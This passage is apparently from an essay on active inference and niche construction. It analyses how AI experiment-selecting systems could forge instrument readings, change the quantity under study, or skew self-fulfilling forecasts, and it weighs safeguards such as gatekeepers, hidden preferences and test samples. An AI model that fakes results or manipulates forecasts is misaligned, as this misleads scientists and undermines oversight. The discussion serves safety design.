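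Defenders redescribe each kind in their own terms. They treat development as a process in which organisms and niche jointly lower their free energy, and natural selection as a comparison between models, where the forms of life that best fit a niche become more common. But these redescriptions don't yet explain the causes, and the grid simulation supports Fabry on this point. The researchers present it as developmental niche construction, but it contains a single agent that doesn't reproduce or grow and sets its preferences in a fixed way. It shows an agent and its surroundings adjusting to each other, which is close to what Fabry allows.

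Constant and colleagues suggest a further simulation in which researchers vary how strongly traces in the environment guide learners, within a trial to represent development and across trials to represent inheritance, and compare the changes in free energy. To address selection, the simulation would also need offspring whose numbers depend on the niche they inherit. Otherwise researchers would again be assuming that lower free energy means greater reproductive success, which is one of the points in dispute.

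### Where the agent ends

These models require a boundary between agent and environment. The programmers set that boundary in the grid simulation by assigning one set of tallies to the agent and the other to the ground. In nature, someone has to decide whether a beaver's dam or a walker's trail is part of the environment or an extension of the animal.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this decision can't be made mathematically. Jelle Bruineberg also led the grid simulation, so the criticism comes from someone who has worked with these models. The paper distinguishes two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model that a scientist builds. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism. Statisticians'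 success with Pearl blankets doesn't support claims about Friston blankets, which need further assumptions about what exists. Bruineberg and colleagues complain that conclusions about real boundaries rest mostly on those assumptions but are credited to the mathematics.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings. The number 1 is likewise the same number among the natural numbers, where no number lies between it and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many do. He also denies that the free energy principle is a claim about what exists. He treats it as physics, and its models as useful fictions that researchers can test and improve. This position is coherent, but it concedes most of what the critics wanted, because if the boundary is a modeling device, the environment's "inference" across it is one too.

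*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) takes a middle position. Few people need to believe that a cell literally has a Markov blanket, but a blanket can still approximate a real boundary, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings, and some approximations are better than others. This seems right for cells, whose membranes we can find without the theory. It is less helpful for trails or social groups, which have no membrane to approximate.

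Another defense is that blankets are common. According to *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to a critique by Raja and colleagues, the probability of finding one approaches certainty as a system gains more dimensions. These are "soft" blankets, which let some influence through, and an index measures how far each is from a perfect blanket. But if almost any way of dividing up a forest yields an approximate blanket, finding one around the beaver gives us little reason to draw the line there.

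Researchers have tried to settle the question with data. The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses a system's motion to label each part as object, boundary or environment. In tests on Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, it most often labeled the moving balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment, with a boundary that appeared briefly at each collision. The next most common labeling made the resting balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. People also see the toy in both ways. The researchers acknowledge that the free energy principle alone isn't enough to choose among the exponentially many possible blankets. They add a preference for the simplest overall description, and say the resulting labels are useful for prediction but have no metaphysical significance.

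*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* examines an earlier six-step argument that the states inside a Markov blanket encode beliefs about the states outside it, and finds that three of the steps don't hold in general. Later formulations make a different claim about which internal states encode the beliefs, so this criticism doesn't apply to them. Anyone who swaps the labels "agent" and "environment" to argue that the environment has beliefs first needs a version of the argument that works for the agent.

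### Looking for tests

In 2018, Constant and colleagues wrote that field-worthy empirical work on the free energy principle was still to come and that their own approach could so far only make predictions. More recent simulations have extended the models. In *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026), agents on a social network communicate with their neighbors, create new things for others to observe, and adopt some of what others create. Groups with shared ideas form along the clusters of the network, and creations spread unevenly. Each agent's niche is made up of other learners, so agents and niche influence each other within the simulation, but the model has not yet been tested against data from human groups.

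*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describes an artificial life experiment that doesn't use active inference, but active inference researchers could borrow its design. Simulated creatures could release a chemical into their surroundings, using 0.05 units of energy. In a sham version they used the same energy but no chemical appeared, so any difference between the versions had to come from the changed environment. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the creatures' actions were equally complex in both versions, and the researchers' main measure of growth stayed at zero in both. The researchers conclude that niche construction alone couldn't raise complexity past its ceiling in a system whose genomes have a fixed alphabet. The fixed alphabet limits how far the result generalizes, but the experiment shows that creatures can alter their environment for a very long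 time without becoming more complex.

Field researchers could run a similar test with the capuchins by clearing the shells and residue from some nut-cracking sites and leaving others alone. If young monkeys learned more slowly at the cleared sites, that would support the claim that the traces help them learn. To support active inference in particular, an active inference model fitted beforehand would have to predict which traces the monkeys visit and when they lose interest, and do so better than a model in which the monkeys go where they have found food.

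## What this implies for systems that choose experiments

An animal may live better by reshaping its surroundings to match its expectations, but an experiment selector that did this to the thing it was studying would only be measuring changes it had made itself. Experimenters also change the world for good reasons, such as when they purify samples, shield detectors and build better instruments. A selector's objective largely determines which kinds of change it has a reason to make.

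### An instrument worth improving

Suppose a fixed quantity is either 0 or 1, with equal odds, and an instrument reads it correctly 70% of the time. One measurement has an expected information gain of 0.082 nats, and two have 0.152. The selector could instead spend its first step raising the instrument's accuracy to 95%. One measurement would then have an expected gain of 0.495 nats.

A selector that plans two steps ahead therefore improves the instrument first, while one that plans a single step never does, because the improvement yields no information by itself. A selector with eleven steps gains slightly more information by spending ten on the instrument and one on measuring than by taking eleven readings at 70% accuracy, which yield 0.492 nats if their errors are independent.

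The selector can favor this change without a preference for any particular result. But the information gain is the same however the accuracy rises. If vibration causes the errors, the selector might put the instrument on a damped table or switch off the ventilation for the whole building. Both options score 0.495 nats unless the designer adds a penalty for switching off the ventilation.

### Forging the reading

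Suppose the selector can also force the instrument to show 1 whatever the quantity is, which yields no information. With the instrument at 95% accuracy and equal preferences for the two readings, expected free energy (G) is 0.199 for measuring and 0.693 for forcing, so the selector measures. If its preferences instead assign probability 0.9 to a reading of 1, G is 0.709 for measuring and 0.105 for forcing, so it forces the reading.

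The switch happens at a preference of about 0.73. It would take 0.80 with a perfect instrument, but only 0.54 with the original 70% instrument. A selector with a poor instrument gives up little information by cheating, so even a slight preference is enough.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't prevent this, because forcing the preferred reading lowers G immediately. With the 70% instrument and a preference of 0.9, a one-step selector computes a G of 1.122 for measuring and 0.105 for forcing, so it forces the reading. A short horizon therefore stops the selector from making the useful change to the instrument but not the harmful one.

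A designer might reward a selector for finding strong alloys or effective drugs but score success by what the instrument shows. The selector would then prefer certain readings, which few designers would deliberately tell it to do. The simulated clinical trial had a similar loophole, since an algorithm that preferred to *see* people alive could check on them too early for any deaths to have occurred.

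Other things can go wrong besides a preference for one reading. Suppose the selector can also set the quantity itself to 1 and then measure it, and that each option takes one step. Here are three ways to score the options, in nats, with the 95% instrument.

| Action | Information about the original value | Uncertainty left about the present value | Average surprise of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
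| Measure | 0.495 | 0.199 | 0.693 |
| Force the reading to 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Set the quantity to 1, then measure | 0 | 0 | 0.199 |

The instructions "learn as much as possible", "end up certain" and "make accurate predictions" favor different actions, though they sound similar. A system that follows the first maximizes the first column, so it measures the quantity. A system that follows the second minimizes the second column, so it changes the quantity. A system that follows the third minimizes the third column, so it fakes the reading.

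### Questions whose answers can change

The second column matters most when the object of study can change. A selector that has to be certain about the state of a cell culture could sterilize the dish. A selector that seeks information gain avoids that mistake, but it could keep resetting the quantity it measures to a random value, because each new value is something new to learn. Ten measurements of a fixed quantity can yield at most 0.693 nats in total. Ten steps that alternate between measuring and scrambling yield 2.47 nats, because each of the five measurements finds a new value. The information seekers in the two-room experiment left the particles moving for much the same reason.

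One remedy is to specify a time in the question. If the selector is rewarded only for information about the value at noon on Monday, changing the value on Tuesday can't increase its reward. This works less well when the aim is to track something that changes, such as a patient's condition, because there is a new value to estimate each day and the selector may be able to influence it.

Stating preferences about the quantity instead of the reading leaves little incentive to fake the reading, but creates a strong incentive to change the quantity being studied. Suppose the designer uses the version of G with preferences over states, and prefers that the quantity be 1 with probability 0.9. Measuring then scores 0.709, forcing the reading 0.511, and setting the quantity 0.304, so a selector that minimizes G sets the quantity. That is appropriate for a doctor who wants a patient to recover, but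 not for a researcher who wants to know how patients fare without treatment.

Legitimate laboratory control makes the reading depend more closely on the answer to the question without changing that answer. Making the instrument more accurate does this. Forcing the reading to a chosen value leaves the quantity unchanged, but the reading no longer depends on it. Setting the quantity itself preserves that dependence but changes the answer. The same physical action can be legitimate for one question and not for another. Giving someone a drug ruins a study of how their illness would have developed untreated, but a study of the drug's effect requires it, and giving the drug doesn't change what that effect is.

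A preparation that passes both tests can still do damage elsewhere, as with the ventilation. Expected information gain doesn't measure that damage, so someone has to add a penalty for it to the objective or forbid the action.

### Interference the selector doesn't know about

So far the selector has had a correct model of what each action does. Suppose instead that its probe warms the sample, which makes the instrument show 1 every time, and that the selector still treats each reading as 95% reliable. After three readings, it puts the odds that the quantity is 1 at 6,859 to one, but it is wrong half the time.

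This selector has no reason to interfere, because its model shows no benefit from interfering. Like the grid agent that wore a path it had no model of, it has an effect it did not plan, but here the effect produces a false conclusion. Adding the warming to the model would let the selector discount the bad readings, making a selector with equal preferences more accurate. But a selector that prefers one result, such as a 1, could also use the model to plan how to make the instrument show it, so the addition would make that selector more dangerous.

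### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories, and another averages over them to estimate how probable an answer is. The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a selector with a preference of 0.9 for one reading has a goal concerning the reading, while a selector with equal preferences over readings does not.

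They argue that designing experiments doesn't require an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In their scheme, the system picks a candidate experiment, samples a theory from its current beliefs and predicts the result if that theory were true. A neural network learns from many such cases to estimate how much each experiment would reveal about the theories. A second network then proposes experiments, favoring those with higher estimates. People run or simulate the proposed experiments, and the results become part of the data for the next round.

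This avoids most of the problems in the instrument example. The score concerns theories about how the world works, which an experiment usually can't change, and it doesn't favor any particular instrument reading. The training signal also comes from imagined results, so the system is never rewarded for what an instrument shows.

A system that scores one experiment at a time can still include useful preparation by proposing "recalibrate the instrument, then measure" as a single experiment worth 0.495 nats. That seems better than using a longer planning horizon, because a reviewer can see the whole procedure before anyone touches the instrument.

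Bengio and colleagues still worry that an AI designing real experiments might tamper with "the sources of information gain". They would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and have the system reason as though its own computations lay outside the world it is studying. With an exact model, tampering would gain nothing, because a reading the system forces provides no information. The greater risk is that the second network learns from estimates of information gain. If the first network's estimates are too high for some kinds of experiment, the second will learn to propose more of them, even if they reveal nothing.

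A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), turns part of the proposal into a formal argument. It requires that training never reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and any later observations of its answers' effects can enter only a new dataset for a new round of training. *AI Safety* (2026) places the predictor within a wider set of controls and describes the same property, that the system can forecast how an action would change the world but doesn't improve its training score by causing the change.

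The paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the target equally well. The other is how far training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training gives no direct signal that favors them. They don't estimate either number, so the bound shows what a developer would have to establish but doesn't yet measure how safe any real system is.

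The argument also has a gap when applied to an experiment selector. It assumes that nobody has picked the data to steer the predictor towards a harmful effect, and that the data become increasingly informative about the world. But a selector helps produce the data by deciding which experiments to run. If it forges readings, even a perfectly honest predictor will learn from the forgeries. The guarantee for the predictor therefore depends on the selector's honesty and can't establish it. The paper also doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the predictor.

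### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Selectors also make forecasts, and researchers may act on them. Suppose technicians tend to repeat readings they didn't expect, so that a final reading of 1 has probability 0.3 plus half of the selector's forecast. A forecast of 0.6 is then correct, because 0.3 plus half of 0.6 is 0.6. Such a forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it remains accurate after people have reacted to it.

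Designers usually reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. One such rule scores a forecaster by the log probability it assigned to what happened, which is surprise with the sign reversed. In the example, an honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected surprise of 0.673 nats. A forecast of 0.82 lowers this to 0.638, even though the reading is then 1 only 71% of the time. The selector scores better by exaggerating because exaggeration makes the results more predictable.

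This is the same case as the third column of the table, except that it involves words instead of a rigged instrument. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events, an assumption that McCarthy stated openly in 1956.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast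 and the true probabilities was 0.10.

A better scoring rule helps only in limited cases. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can design rules that make the forecast with the highest expected score as close to honest as they like. But the reward for accuracy must then vary enormously across the range of probabilities. An expert might gain millions for precision near two thirds and a few cents for precision near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan's earlier *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) presents a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model has two outcomes and includes audits.

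A more promising approach changes what the forecaster optimizes. The forecaster treats the current probabilities as given, fits its forecast to them, lets people react, and repeats. In the technician example, a forecast of 0.82 leads to 0.71, then to about 0.66, halving the distance from 0.6 each time. The forecasts converge on an honest one without the forecaster ever working out how they could shift the results in its favor.

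Honesty doesn't always determine which forecast to publish, because several can be honest at once. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The log score rates 10% and 90% equally and both above 60%, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

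Bengio and colleagues describe a case where steering would be even harder to spot. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move becomes the true probability. A forecaster could gradually lead the number to a target by saying 75% whenever it is below the target and 25% whenever it is above, and every forecast would be accurate. Their symmetry condition requires a predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike, which rules out most such targets but not zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

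They propose leaving the choice among multiple honest forecasts to separate software with explicit rules that people can inspect. Someone must then decide what makes one honest forecast better than another, but that choice is no longer hidden inside the predictor. For experiments, the simplest precaution may be to seal the forecast until the technicians have recorded the readings. This takes little effort, but it isn't possible when people need the forecast to set up the experiment.

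### When expectations double as preferences

Active inference, by contrast, builds preferences into the agent's model. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) hope to use this for safety. On their account, an agent that learns how people model the world would also learn what those people want, and could act to bring it about. They define a person's well-being as the log probability of their data under their own model, and harm as the negative of this, which is the same quantity as surprise.

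Under this definition, an assistant that chooses experiments to minimize harm to a scientist should sometimes forge the result. Suppose the scientist expects a reading of 1 with probability 0.9, when the odds are really even. An honest measurement causes the scientist 1.20 nats of surprise on average, while a forged reading of 1 causes 0.105.

Looking further ahead might change the assistant's choice, since a false result could cause more surprise once others fail to repeat it. But Da Costa and colleagues note that the assistant would take its planning horizon from the person it serves, so it wouldn't look beyond the next publication if the scientist doesn't. They accept that such agents might deceive people for their own good or override explicit orders, and suggest limiting the agents' power to intervene until the agents understand people well.

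They also argue that expected free energy makes agents cautious, because it penalizes both risk and ambiguity. In the instrument example, forging has a risk of 0.105 and no ambiguity, while measuring has a risk of 0.511 and an ambiguity of 0.199, so forging counts as the more cautious choice. Expected free energy makes an agent cautious about missing its preferred outcomes, which protects an experiment only if those outcomes include honest results.

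Learning preferences from data carries a further risk. Suppose a selector studies a series of samples, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and sets its preferences by counting past readings, starting with a count of one for each value. If the first two samples read 1, its preference for 1 rises to 0.75. Measuring the third sample then has a G of 0.342, while forging a reading of 1 has a G of 0.288, so the selector forges. Each forged reading further strengthens its preference for 1.

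Preferences can affect which theories an agent believes. Friston and colleagues describe a prior that favors models in which observations are informative and preferred outcomes are likely. With a preference of 0.9 for a reading of 1, such a prior would make "the reading is always 1" nine times as probable as "the reading is always 0" before the agent had seen anything. A few good measurements would overcome this bias, but a scientist still shouldn't favor a theory because it predicts preferred readings, and a designer can remove the bias by keeping the preferences equal. It makes sense for any experimenter to work in the same order as the agent in the three-ball study, which had no preferences over outcomes until it had adopted a rule.

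A system that chooses experiments can sometimes also change the structure it is trying to learn. Da Costa and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of a game in which an action removes another object or kills another agent. If the score rewards certainty about the present structure, the system can do as well by removing a puzzling part of the world as by understanding it. Their proposal as a whole is still conceptual, but they point to AXIOM, which applies the structure-learning part and masters arcade games within 10,000 steps.

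*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) proposes a research system that could identify and revise the basic assumptions of a science. Its design combines models, feedback from experiments and human guidance. The system could run on its own in principle, but human decisions are expected to play a key role. That seems wise because, as the instrument example suggests, a system that can revise its basic concepts may also redefine the quantity it is supposed to measure. Someone outside the system therefore needs to keep track of the original question.

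### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard against forged results is to give the selector no preference between readings. It can still investigate just as well, but it has no reason to avoid expensive or harmful experiments. Adding a fixed penalty for known kinds of tampering is less reliable, because a stronger preference requires a larger penalty. At a preference of 0.9, a penalty of 0.61 nats is enough to make measuring the better choice, but at 0.99 it takes 1.81 nats.

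In the example, planning one step at a time reduces the information gained over two steps from 0.495 to 0.152 nats, and it still permits forging. Letting the selector propose complete procedures for people to approve recovers the lost information, but approval takes time and reviewers have to notice when a procedure goes too far.

Designers can also tell the selector to reason as though it couldn't influence anything outside the planned experiment. This removes the incentive to exploit such an influence, but the influence remains, so a selector whose probe warms the sample would still draw false conclusions. Another problem, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that an imagined situation that contradicts the data has zero probability, so any answer about it counts as correct. They would refuse questions about such situations.

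A separate program can check plans before anyone carries them out. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, propose a gatekeeper that scores an agent's plans by free energy, under preferences that the agent can't see. Hiding the preferences makes it harder for the agent to satisfy them as written without serving their purpose. They tested it on simulated cars. Every five steps the gatekeeper generated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and took control if the risk passed a threshold. Safety improved even when only a few cars had gatekeepers. However, the traffic in these futures had no hidden states, so judging the plans was much easier than judging an experiment whose outcome nobody knows.

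The choice of formula matters here too. Walters and colleagues suggest penalizing information in safety-critical settings and rewarding it in research. The formula that penalizes it is the free energy of the future. If the gatekeeper has no preference about the quantity, this formula gives measuring a score of 0.693 and forging a score of 0, where lower is better. A laboratory that chose this formula because it sounded safer would have a gatekeeper that favored fake readings.

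A gatekeeper adds little if it shares the selector's mistakes, and a strict threshold will block useful experiments as well as bad ones. *AI Safety* recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent. Laboratories already use one such control when they test their instruments on samples whose values they know. If a sample is known to be 0, an unrigged instrument with 95% accuracy shows 1 in one case out of twenty, and a rigged one shows 1 every time. Two such tests are therefore 400 times more likely to both show 1 if the instrument is rigged. The tests use two steps that reveal nothing about the original question, and the selector mustn't be able to tell which samples are tests.

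Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues argue in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026) that as agents explore more, external constraints lose their effect and people must control the agents by setting their preferences. The instrument example partly supports this. Equal preferences remove the selector's motive for forging, however many methods of forging it discovers, whereas a list of forbidden actions covers only the methods someone has thought of. But equal preferences do nothing about the ventilation, so external limits are still needed to prevent damage outside the experiment.

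### Where selectors differ from organisms

A system that chooses experiments need not reshape its world as organisms do. An animal's survival depends on what it observes, but the system continues to exist whatever the instrument reads. Its designer can make the possible readings equally acceptable, and the system then has no preferred reading to bring about.

Results from the trained agents don't close this gap. A selector rewarded for a steady picture of the world, as the IC2 agents were, might well interfere with what it studies. That is a reason to choose its objective carefully, but it isn't evidence about selectors in general. Selectors also usually choose from a list of experiments that someone else carries out, whereas animals act directly on their surroundings.

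In other respects, selectors resemble organisms more than a designer might like. They leave altered instruments and data to whatever system learns from them next, much as worms leave altered soil to their offspring. A trained selector may also have preferences that nobody wrote into its objective. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems can pick up goals by imitating people or learning to please them.

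Selection can produce such preferences even when no one designed or trained a selector to have them. Suppose a laboratory tries a hundred selectors, one of which forges every reading as 1. Each studies five new quantities, and the laboratory keeps only those that report five readings of 1, because it finds those results exciting. An honest selector passes by luck one time in 32, so about three honest ones remain alongside the forger, which makes up roughly a quarter of the group. After a second round of the same test, the chance that a surviving selector is the forger is about 90%. If the laboratory instead kept the selectors that were most accurate on samples of known value, it would probably discard the forger early.
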